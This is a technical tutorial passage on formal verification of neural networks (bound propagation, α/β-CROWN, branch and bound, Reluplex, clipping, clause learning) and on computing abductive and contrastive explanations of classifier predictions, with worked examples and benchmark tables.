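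The lines depend on the bounds l and u for every neuron. CROWN computes these bounds in the same way, treating each neuron as the output. Zhang and colleagues also derived suitable lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan activations, and they could bound the output of a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Choosing the slopes

For an unstable neuron, h ≥ αz is true for any slope α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can choose which line to use as the ReLU's lower bound. The best slope depends on the question. If we want a lower limit on y, slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. But if x₁ is restricted to between 0.5 and 1, slopes of 0 still give only y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1, which is the exact minimum.

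*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the verifier adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step improvement similar to the one used to train networks. This way of choosing slopes is now called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping the search early makes the limit looser but never wrong.

The older alternative was to use a linear programming solver to find the best limit allowed by all the inequalities for each unstable neuron (h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line). With the right slopes, α-CROWN reaches the same limit. It can also find a better one, because adjusting the slopes tightens l and u in the later layers, and these stay fixed in the linear program.

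None of this improves the limit of 3 in the example. The upper line has no adjustable slope, and the values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy every inequality in the linear program. In the real network, both hidden values would be 1 at that point. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound but incomplete, because a property can hold for the network but not for its relaxation.

### Splitting into cases

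The lines are inexact only for unstable neurons. Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem into a case where a chosen neuron is on and a case where it is off, then computing new limits in each. For the example, the tree of cases is:

- **h₁ off.** Then y = h₂, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further work.
- **h₁ on.** Then y = z₁ + h₂. Replacing h₂ with its upper line gives 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits on the second neuron.
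  - **h₂ off.** Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
  - **h₂ on.** Then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

Every allowed input falls under one of the three leaves, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. y equals 2 whenever x₁ is 1, so the limit is exact. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the tree has only three leaves because the verifier settled the first case without splitting on h₂. In a large network, settling a case near the top of the tree can spare the verifier from checking an enormous number of patterns below it.

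A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5, CROWN's limits on the three pieces are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which is enough to prove the property. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this method for control problems, where networks often have only a few inputs. Xu and colleagues think the method cannot scale to images, which have thousands of inputs.

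Cutting the inputs into smaller pieces could never prove the stronger property that y is at most 2. The piece that contains the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 leaves the second neuron unstable however small it is, so the limit on y there stays slightly above 2. Splitting on neurons always ends because there are finitely many neurons.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues took a different approach with Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that satisfy all the equations, though some may be outside their permitted ranges. It repeatedly picks an out-of-range variable and brings it back into range by adjusting others that can change without leaving their own ranges. If no such adjustment is possible for an out-of-range variable, the constraints have no solution.

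Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z and h, and temporarily allows h to differ from the ReLU value, max(0, z). It first repairs any values that are out of range, then any neuron where h is not max(0, z). It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

Repairs are often enough to find a solution. In one of Katz and colleagues' examples, a small network returns its input unchanged, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Every value starts at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, then the value of the hidden neuron that feeds it, then that neuron's weighted sum, and finally the input. All the constraints then hold, without a split.

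When no solution exists, each repair breaks another constraint. In the two-neuron formula, y could start at 2.5 with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. Setting z₁ to 2 makes the first neuron consistent but forces both inputs to 1, so z₂ is 0 and h₂ should be 0. Changing h₂ to 0 lowers y to 2, which is out of range. The other repair, raising z₂ to 0.5, forces x₂ down to 0.5, so z₁ no longer matches h₁. Eventually Reluplex splits, and simplex finds a contradiction in each of the three cases above. Reluplex is complete because it can always fall back on splitting.

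Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three, two SMT solvers answered two each, and two others answered none. All eight questions had solutions, so the comparison mainly shows how well repairs find solutions. The harder test was the property that Reluplex proved for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of a network's ReLUs often tightened the limits enough to fix all the others.

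Researchers still build on the algorithm, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) takes it up for convolutional networks.

### Carrying the split conditions with multipliers

CROWN remains incomplete even when combined with splitting, because it cannot use the conditions that define a case.

In the two-neuron network with x₁ between 0.5 and 1, the property that y is at least 0.9 is true, because y is never less than 2x₁. Slopes of 1 would prove it immediately, but a verifier that fixes both slopes at 0 gets a lower limit of 0 and starts splitting. In the case where h₁ is on and h₂ is off, y equals x₁ + x₂. This case also requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, so x₂ is at least x₁, and y is at least 1. But CROWN doesn't use that condition. It minimizes x₁ + x₂ over the whole box and gets −0.5. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier can't prove the property even though it is true.

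A linear programming solver can treat the condition as one more inequality, but solving a linear program for every case is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, used a multiplier instead. Since x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative throughout the case, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to y, for any β ≥ 0, can only lower it or leave it the same:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which is at least 1, and this settles the case. The verifier improves β and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and any non-negative β gives a valid limit.

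Multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. The two neurons cannot both be off, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would then both be zero or negative, and they add up to 2x₁, which is at least 1. The case still looks like a violation, because y is 0 when both neurons are off. Adding β times each expression to y gives y a lower limit of at least β, for every positive β. This contradicts y being 0, so no input belongs to this case.

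Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with splitting on ReLUs is complete. α-CROWN alone could not detect empty cases, so Xu and colleagues had to use a linear programming solver for that check, which they called as rarely as possible.

### Why bound propagation suits GPUs

Simplex is hard to run in parallel because each adjustment depends on the one before. CROWN's backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications like those used to train the network, and graphics processors (GPUs) are designed for these. The cases in the tree also all use the same operations with different numbers, so a GPU can compute limits for thousands of them at once.

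Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on a small image classifier against an earlier verifier that chose neurons by the same rule but solved a linear program for each case. Over 100 properties, with a limit of one hour each, the earlier verifier examined about 1,000 branches per property, averaged 2,368 seconds, and ran out of time on 36%. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches per property, averaged 226 seconds, and ran out of time on 6%. With a better rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%.

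### Cutting planes and clipping

Faster hardware does not stop the tree from growing exponentially, so much of the later work tries to make it smaller.

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation may not. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every allowed input. It rules out the false solution with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and lowers the limit on y from 3 to 2 without splitting. The upper lines can't do this because each concerns only one neuron, while the cut links two. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to bound propagation on a GPU. These cuts are generic, and the paper suggests that ones designed for neural networks might be stronger or faster to find. A later method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the tree instead.

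*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses limits that the verifier has already computed. CROWN's first result for the example was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves the property only where x₁ is at most 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard that part of the region, leaving x₁ between 0.5 and 1. There, z₁ and z₂ range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, so the upper line becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. The new limit is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, and this completes the proof without any splits.

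This version, called relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to the limits of individual neurons, which is more precise but takes more work. Zhou and colleagues added both to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods above:

| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | Subproblems | 142 million | 92 million | 5.3 million |
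| | Time | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | Subproblems | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million |
| | Time | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | Subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| | Time | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, the verifier was slower with complete clipping than with none. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor guide to speed. Clipping let the verifier settle at most one more instance on these benchmarks, but it made a larger difference on a hard stability problem for a simulated four-rotor aircraft. There, the verifier finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping, after 1.5 billion subproblems, but had not finished after three days without clipping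 or with relaxed clipping alone.

Clipping also helped to prove more properties of image classifiers. Combined with BICCOS, it raised the number proved from 121 to 131 for one set of networks trained on small colour photographs in 100 classes. At most 168 of the properties could have been true.

### Learning from contradictions

Branch and bound can waste time by deriving the same contradiction repeatedly in different parts of the tree. SAT solvers avoid this with clause learning. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

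*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought this to network verification with a tool called NeuralSAT. It gives each neuron a true-or-false variable for whether the neuron is on. A SAT solver chooses values for these variables, and bound propagation checks whether the choices are compatible with a violation of the property. In the two-neuron example, NeuralSAT might first choose "h₁ off". Then y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "h₁ is on". Trying "h₂ off" produces another contradiction and the clause "h₂ is on". With both neurons on, y is still at most 2, and no choices are left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

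In this example, the clauses only repeat the tree. They become useful when a contradiction deep in a large tree comes from only a few choices. Suppose a verifier has fixed twenty neurons, but the contradiction follows from neuron 8 being on and neuron 41 being off. The clause "8 is off or 41 is on" then rules out that combination for every setting of the other neurons. NeuralSAT also restarts occasionally, dropping its choices but keeping its clauses, so that an unlucky early choice wastes less time. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53% more problems on a benchmark they selected as challenging.

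Reluplex used a simpler form of the same analysis. If a contradiction appeared after eight nested splits but followed from the first five, Reluplex could undo the last three at once. It didn't keep a clause for use elsewhere in the search.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits, especially the first few, affects the size of the tree. Most verifiers choose a split by quickly estimating how much each option would improve the limits. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN also tries out the most promising splits before choosing one.

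In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one, but only near the top of the tree. Working in Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, they score each candidate split by how many other neurons it fixes as on or off in each of its two branches. If the numbers are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that fixes five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that fixes nine and one scores about 0.8, because its second branch would remain almost as hard as before. The trial splits can also reveal facts worth keeping. For example, a neuron that is on in both branches must be on whichever branch is true.

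The paper reports that lookahead solved up to 57% more instances, a figure from one Marabou benchmark where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. With Marabou's other splitting rule, the number rose from 19 to 24 on the same benchmark, and on some digit classifiers lookahead solved slightly fewer problems than before. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more problems across six sets of image-classification problems and cut average solving times by roughly 10–20% on most sets. The extra computation is easiest to justify on hard problems. In Marabou, lookahead slowed one easy problem from 0.2 seconds to 2.5 but cut a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

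### What each answer entitles one to say

"Proved" is one of four kinds of answer a verifier can return. It covers every allowed input, provided that the formula describes the right network and the verifier has no bugs. It does not cover inputs outside the allowed region, even those just beyond its edge. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the method used. Kaulen and colleagues describe one competition tool, NNV, that includes a statistical method for larger networks. That method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

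A counterexample shows that the formula has a solution. The competition organisers ran each reported counterexample through the network and ignored the tool's reported output. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, while "unknown" and timeouts scored zero. A counterexample does not show how common violations are, since it may be the only one in the region or one of many.

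Bound propagation alone does not produce counterexamples, because the input that maximizes the relaxation may not violate the property in the actual network. α,β-CROWN therefore begins with an attack, which searches directly for an input that does. If the attack fails, the verifier tries bound propagation without splitting before it starts branch and bound.

When a verifier returns "unknown", it has not determined whether the property holds, but the limits it computed are still valid. For the two-neuron network, CROWN alone shows that y never exceeds 3, but not whether y stays below 2.5.

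A timeout is also inconclusive, even from a complete verifier. It doesn't show that the network fails, and the lack of a counterexample isn't evidence of robustness. Still, every finished case is a proof for the inputs it covers, and the worst limit among all the current cases is valid for the whole region. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN early for this reason, and it still proved more than several methods designed only to give limits.

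Careful researchers report undecided cases separately. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Wang and colleagues proved robustness for 46.5% of 200 photographs when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. For 35%, the classifier misclassified the original photograph or an attack found a counterexample. The other 18.5% were undecided. Four years later, Zhou and colleagues used clipping and cuts to raise the proved share to 51.5% on the same network with the same allowed change, so the increase came from better verification rather than a more robust network.

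## What is a formal explanation of a prediction, and how is it computed?

A solver that can prove properties of a model can also explain its individual predictions. Someone who is refused a loan may want to know why, or what would have to be different for the application to succeed. Both questions can be stated exactly in logic. To answer them, a program fixes some of the applicant's details, lets the others vary, and uses a solver to check whether the decision can change.

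### "Why?" and "why not?"

Let f be the model, v the input and f(v) the predicted class. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction if:

for every allowed input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that would become insufficient if any one of them were left out. It explains why the network made its prediction.

A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?". Changing the features in S can change the prediction if:

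there is an allowed input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

S is a contrastive explanation if this is true of S but not of any smaller part of it. For models that output a number instead of a class, Marques-Silva treats the prediction as unchanged if it moves by no more than a chosen amount, so both definitions still apply.

The two-neuron network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose it predicts "high" when y is at least 1. At (1, 0), y is 2, so the prediction is "high". With x₁ held at 1, y equals (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 for every x₂, so {x₁} is sufficient for the prediction. {x₂} is not sufficient, because with x₂ held at 0, y falls to 0 when x₁ does. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}.

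At (0.2, 1), y is 1.2 and the class is again "high". Lowering x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 0.2 reduces y to 0.4, and lowering x₁ to −1 while x₂ stays at 1 reduces y to 0. Changing either input alone is enough to change the class, so the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}, and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* called its version prime-implicant explanations. An implicant is a condition that guarantees the prediction, and it is prime if no part of it can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues arrived at abductive explanations independently by studying abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Marques-Silva points out that the two definitions are equivalent.

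Shih, Choi and Darwiche first compile the whole classifier into a decision diagram, which makes explanations easy to find. But for a simple Bayesian classifier with n yes-no features, the diagram may need on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² nodes. Ignatiev and colleagues instead call a solver for each prediction, without compiling the classifier.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Their deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input, then goes through the features one by one:

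1. Free the feature, so that it can take any allowed value.
2. Give the solver a formula stating that the features still fixed have their original values and the class is different.
3. If the formula is unsatisfiable, leave the feature free. If it has a solution, fix the feature again.

The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. At (1, 0), the program first frees x₁. The solver finds the counterexample (0, 0), so the program fixes x₁ at 1 again. The program then frees x₂, and the solver proves that the class cannot change, so the explanation is {x₁}.

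The algorithm needs only one solver call per feature because sufficiency is monotone. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fewer inputs then match it. If the algorithm keeps a feature because freeing it allowed a counterexample, that feature remains necessary. Later steps only free more features, so freeing this one at the end would still allow the same counterexample.

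If the solver runs out of time on a call, the program can keep that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, though it may contain unnecessary features.

The explanation can depend on the order in which the program frees the features. The voting forest from earlier approves a loan exactly when income is above 50 and debt is at most 40. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 50, and either number alone guarantees the refusal. The program returns {debt} if it frees income first and {income} if it frees debt first. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who hears only that the debt is too high might pay it off and be refused again because of the income.

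### How each kind of explanation determines the other

The refused applicant has two abductive explanations, {income} and {debt}, and one contrastive explanation, {income, debt}, because approval requires changing both. The network's prediction at (0.2, 1) has one abductive explanation with two features and two contrastive explanations with one feature each.

A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one element with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that a prediction's abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit the collection of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

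A sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in a contrastive explanation that lies outside the set could change the class while the whole set stayed fixed, which contradicts its sufficiency. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is sufficient, because the features outside it never include a complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot change the class.

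This result comes from older work on contradictory formulas. In the formula for (0.2, 1), the description of the network and the condition "the class is not high" are hard constraints, and the statements x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1 are soft constraints, which the program may drop. Together they are unsatisfiable. An abductive explanation corresponds to a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones but would no longer do so if any member were removed. A contrastive explanation corresponds to a minimal correction subset, which is a set of soft constraints whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, when removing only some of them would not. Raymond Reiter proved the hitting-set relationship in the 1980s while studying how to diagnose faulty systems, and researchers have since developed many algorithms for listing both kinds of subset. Explanation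 tools can use these algorithms with little change.

The relationship also gives a way to find the smallest abductive explanation. Deletion guarantees only that no feature is spare, and another explanation may have fewer features. The alternative used by Ignatiev and colleagues in 2019 works upwards from the empty set. At (0.2, 1), it could go as follows:

- With nothing fixed, the solver returns (−1, 0), which differs from the input in both features. Any explanation must therefore contain x₁ or x₂.
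- With x₁ fixed, it returns (0.2, 0), so any explanation must contain x₂.
- With x₂ fixed, it returns (−1, 1), so any explanation must contain x₁.
- With both fixed, no counterexample exists, so {x₁, x₂} is the smallest explanation.

At each step, the program tries a smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far, so the first set that works is as small as possible. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

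### Decision trees

Explaining a prediction of a single decision tree doesn't require a solver. A set of features is sufficient if its fixed values rule out every leaf that predicts another class, and a program can check this by going through those leaves. The check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and the deletion algorithm repeats it once for each feature.

A decision tree's path to a leaf can contain conditions that aren't needed to explain the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for long items and "read" for short items that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "read" if the author is known and "skip" if the author is unknown. The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but the one about the thread is redundant because the tree predicts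 "read" for every short item by a known author.

Contrastive explanations are also easy to list. For each leaf whose class differs from the prediction, the program records which features would have to change to reach it, then discards any set that contains another. Each leaf gives at most one set, so the number of contrastive explanations cannot exceed the number of leaves.

For a short item by a known author that starts a new thread, reaching one "skip" leaf requires changing the length, and reaching the other requires changing both the thread and the author. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. The minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each are {length, thread} and {length, author}, and these are the abductive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues worked this example out by inspection and concluded that {length, thread} was the only one.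 They missed {length, author}, which the algorithm would have found, even though the tree has only four leaves.

### Forests and boosted trees

Finding even one abductive explanation is computationally hard for random forests, because a program can no longer check each leaf separately. Each step of the deletion algorithm requires solving a SAT problem to determine whether the forest can return the other class when some of the applicant's details are fixed.

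For boosted trees, a MaxSAT solver can find the highest or lowest score possible when some features are fixed. The boosted loan forest refused an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30. With debt fixed at 30 and income free to vary, the highest possible score is −0.1, which is too low for approval, so debt alone is sufficient for the refusal. With income fixed at 60 and debt free, the highest score is 1.6, so income alone is not sufficient. The abductive explanation is therefore {debt}, which means that a higher income would not have helped the applicant.

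Under the definition so far, this explanation covers only debts of exactly 30. Marques-Silva describes extensions that allow inequalities instead of exact values. In this example, the condition "debt above 20" guarantees refusal, which is more useful to know.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested how practical it is to list every explanation. They trained boosted ensembles with 50 trees of depth 3 per class on six datasets about subjects such as income, lending and reoffending. They then computed all the abductive and contrastive explanations for every instance:

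| Dataset | Abductive explanations per instance | Contrastive explanations per instance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 s |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 s |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 s |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 s |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 s |
| German | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 s |

The abductive explanations were fairly short, averaging between about two and eight features depending on the dataset, and the contrastive ones were usually shorter.

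If a prediction has 59 valid explanations and a bank gives the applicant only one, the bank can choose the one that sounds best. A complete list prevents this and shows which features appear in every explanation and which appear in none. Sometimes a partial list is enough to identify a feature that appears in every abductive explanation. If changing one feature alone can change the class, that feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so it must include this one.

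One-feature contrastive explanations can also expose a flaw in a model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained 100 boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge changed the prediction. The generator often left a few grey pixels at the edges, which are rare in real images, and the trees had learned to use them to identify fakes.

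Listing every abductive explanation is not always feasible. Checking whether a feature appears in any of them is harder than an ordinary SAT problem, because a program has to search over sets of features as well as over inputs. According to Marques-Silva, a method for random forests that calls a SAT solver repeatedly does this check orders of magnitude faster than a direct translation into a more expressive logic.

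### Inputs that cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient set covers every allowed input, including combinations of features that no real applicant could have, so a single such combination is enough to keep a feature in an explanation if it is a counterexample.

Suppose the voting forest approves an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10. Income alone is not sufficient, because the forest would refuse someone with the same income and a debt of 45. But if a regulation caps every debt at half of income, anyone with an income of 60 has a debt of at most 30. The forest approves all such applicants, so {income} becomes sufficient.

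A program can account for this by adding the regulation to the hard constraints. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* shows that the constrained problem can be reduced to the ordinary one, so existing tools still work. By definition, an impossible input cannot be a counterexample, so we can assume that the model gives it the predicted class without changing the result.

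Adding a constraint cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so explanations can only stay the same or become shorter. Contrastive explanations also become more realistic, because each one has to correspond to a possible applicant. But the guarantee now depends on the constraint being true. If some people have debts above the cap, the proof doesn't cover them.

This works well for tables of data, where many of the rules are known, but it is much less useful for images.

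### Neural networks

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm on neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, using twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. With a mixed-integer solver, computing an explanation took less than a second on average for every dataset. The average explanation contained between 29% and 87% of the features, depending on the dataset, with an overall mean of about 60%.

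Searching for the smallest explanations shortened them only slightly. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, the average length fell from 4.6 votes to 3.5 out of 16. On a hepatitis dataset, it fell from 11.4 features to 9.4, while the average time rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.9. For three datasets, the program could not find the smallest explanations for all the samples within half an hour.

Explanations were much harder to compute for images. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits, computing one explanation took 53 seconds on average, and the explanation contained about 64% of the 784 pixels, or around 500. The search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

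The explanations also depended heavily on the order in which the program freed the pixels. When it started from the top left corner, it freed most of the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but gave a viewer little idea of why the image was a 3. When it started with the pixels furthest from the centre, the pixels it kept were concentrated in the middle.

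Even then, the explanation for a 1 did not follow the shape of the digit. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a 1 often fits inside the outline of a 3, so some background pixels have to stay dark to keep the image from becoming a 3. A person explaining the prediction would probably mention only the stroke, which is not enough to guarantee the prediction.

These results suggest that length is the most serious practical objection to abductive explanations of image classifiers. A list of 500 pixels is a valid proof, but it is hard to learn from. Accepting sets that work for most inputs rather than all could shorten the list. However, this weaker sufficiency is not monotone, so the argument for the deletion algorithm fails.

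Speed has also been slow to improve. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) put the limit for such explanations at networks with a few tens of ReLUs. Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that there had been no observable improvement since the 2019 experiments.

Some work aims to make each solver call faster. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of a feature in half and simplifies the network separately on each part, where more of its neurons are always on or always off. A feature can be freed only if the proof succeeds on every part. This reduced computation time by up to about 40% for deeper networks on some datasets, but for small networks the extra work often took more time than it saved. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses bound propagation to speed up solver calls.

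### Explanations within a small distance

Changing the definition brought larger gains. Huang and Marques-Silva require a set of features to guarantee the prediction only for inputs within a distance ε of the original. Each step of the deletion algorithm then becomes a local robustness question in which some features are held fixed. Any sound and complete robustness verifier can answer it, and the algorithm still poses at most one question per feature.

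The result depends on ε. For the two-neuron network at (0.2, 1), suppose each input can move by at most ε, without leaving the range from −1 to 1:

| ε | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | the empty set |
| 0.15 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.25 | {x₁, x₂} |

At 0.05, the network is locally robust, so neither input needs to stay fixed. At 0.15, moving both inputs can lower y to 0.9, but fixing either one keeps y at 1.05 or more. At 0.25, moving one input is enough to lower y to 0.95.

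Restricting the distance also rules out many impossible inputs, because an image that differs only slightly from a photograph still looks like a photograph. But the explanation then identifies only the pixels that must stay fixed to keep small changes to the others from altering the class. Pixels outside the explanation may still matter a great deal if they change by more than ε. The guarantee would no longer apply, for example, if someone painted over the background of a traffic sign. And when no change within ε alters the class, the explanation is empty and gives no reason for the prediction.

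VeriX, a tool that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the deletion algorithm within such a distance, using the verifier Marabou. To get shorter explanations, it can order the pixels by how sensitive the prediction is to each one. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free whole groups of pixels with one solver call. If this fails, it splits the group in half and tries again, much like a binary search.

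Both tools still depend on the order of the pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing every pixel separately, in parallel, and then freeing all those that passed would be much faster but unsound. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.15, either input can be freed while the other stays fixed, but freeing both allows the class to change.

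FAME avoids this mistake by adding up the possible effects of the pixels. CROWN provides a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score could rise relative to the predicted class's. While all the pixels are fixed, this bound must be negative, and its distance from zero is the margin for that rival. Freeing a pixel uses up part of each margin, so a group of pixels can safely be freed together if the sum of their possible effects stays within the margin for every rival.

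In an example from the paper, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing pixel A uses 2 units of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel B uses 7 and 4, and pixel C uses 3 and 3. FAME frees C first because it uses at most 30% of either budget, and then frees A, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so B stays fixed.

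CROWN's bounds are loose when many pixels can vary at once, which would leave little or no budget. FAME therefore first computes the bounds for a region where only a limited number of pixels can change at once. After freeing a group of pixels, it computes new bounds and tries to free more.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), leaving out images for which the prediction was already robust. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it:

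| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

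FAME gains speed by giving up the guarantee that every feature in the explanation is necessary. A pixel may remain only because CROWN's bounds were too loose to show that it was unnecessary. The last column shows the result of then using VeriX+ to remove any pixels that an exact solver could show to be unnecessary. VeriX+ removed about nine pixels on average for one network and fewer than one for the others.

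These networks are small, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a residual network for small colour photographs, in which each colour value could change by up to 2/255. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, which adds a final check of individual pixels, the paper gives an average of 241 freed pixels. It does not explain why a step meant to free more pixels left fewer free. By either figure, the explanation still contains more than half of the image on average.

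Another approach is to replace the network itself with a smaller one, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues do in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (ICML 2025). The smaller network is built so that any set of features that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to prove that a set is sufficient, the program gradually makes it larger and more precise. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) note in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that each solver call then takes less computation, but that the method is still sensitive to the number of features.

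### Explanations that are not lists of features

A list of features cannot express a relationship between them. At (0.2, 1), the abductive explanation over the whole input range is {x₁, x₂}, which guarantees the class "high" only at that exact point. But the first neuron is on there and the second is off, and y equals x₁ + x₂ wherever this holds. The condition "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂" therefore also guarantees "high", and it covers a whole triangle of inputs.

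Kolárik and colleagues compute such explanations with a program that can fix some or all of the neurons in the on or off state they have for the given input, which removes most of the case splits. The solver then proves that the input cannot belong to another class, and a technique called Craig interpolation extracts from this proof a more general condition on the inputs that is still sufficient. The explanation combines this condition with the inequalities that keep the fixed neurons in their states.

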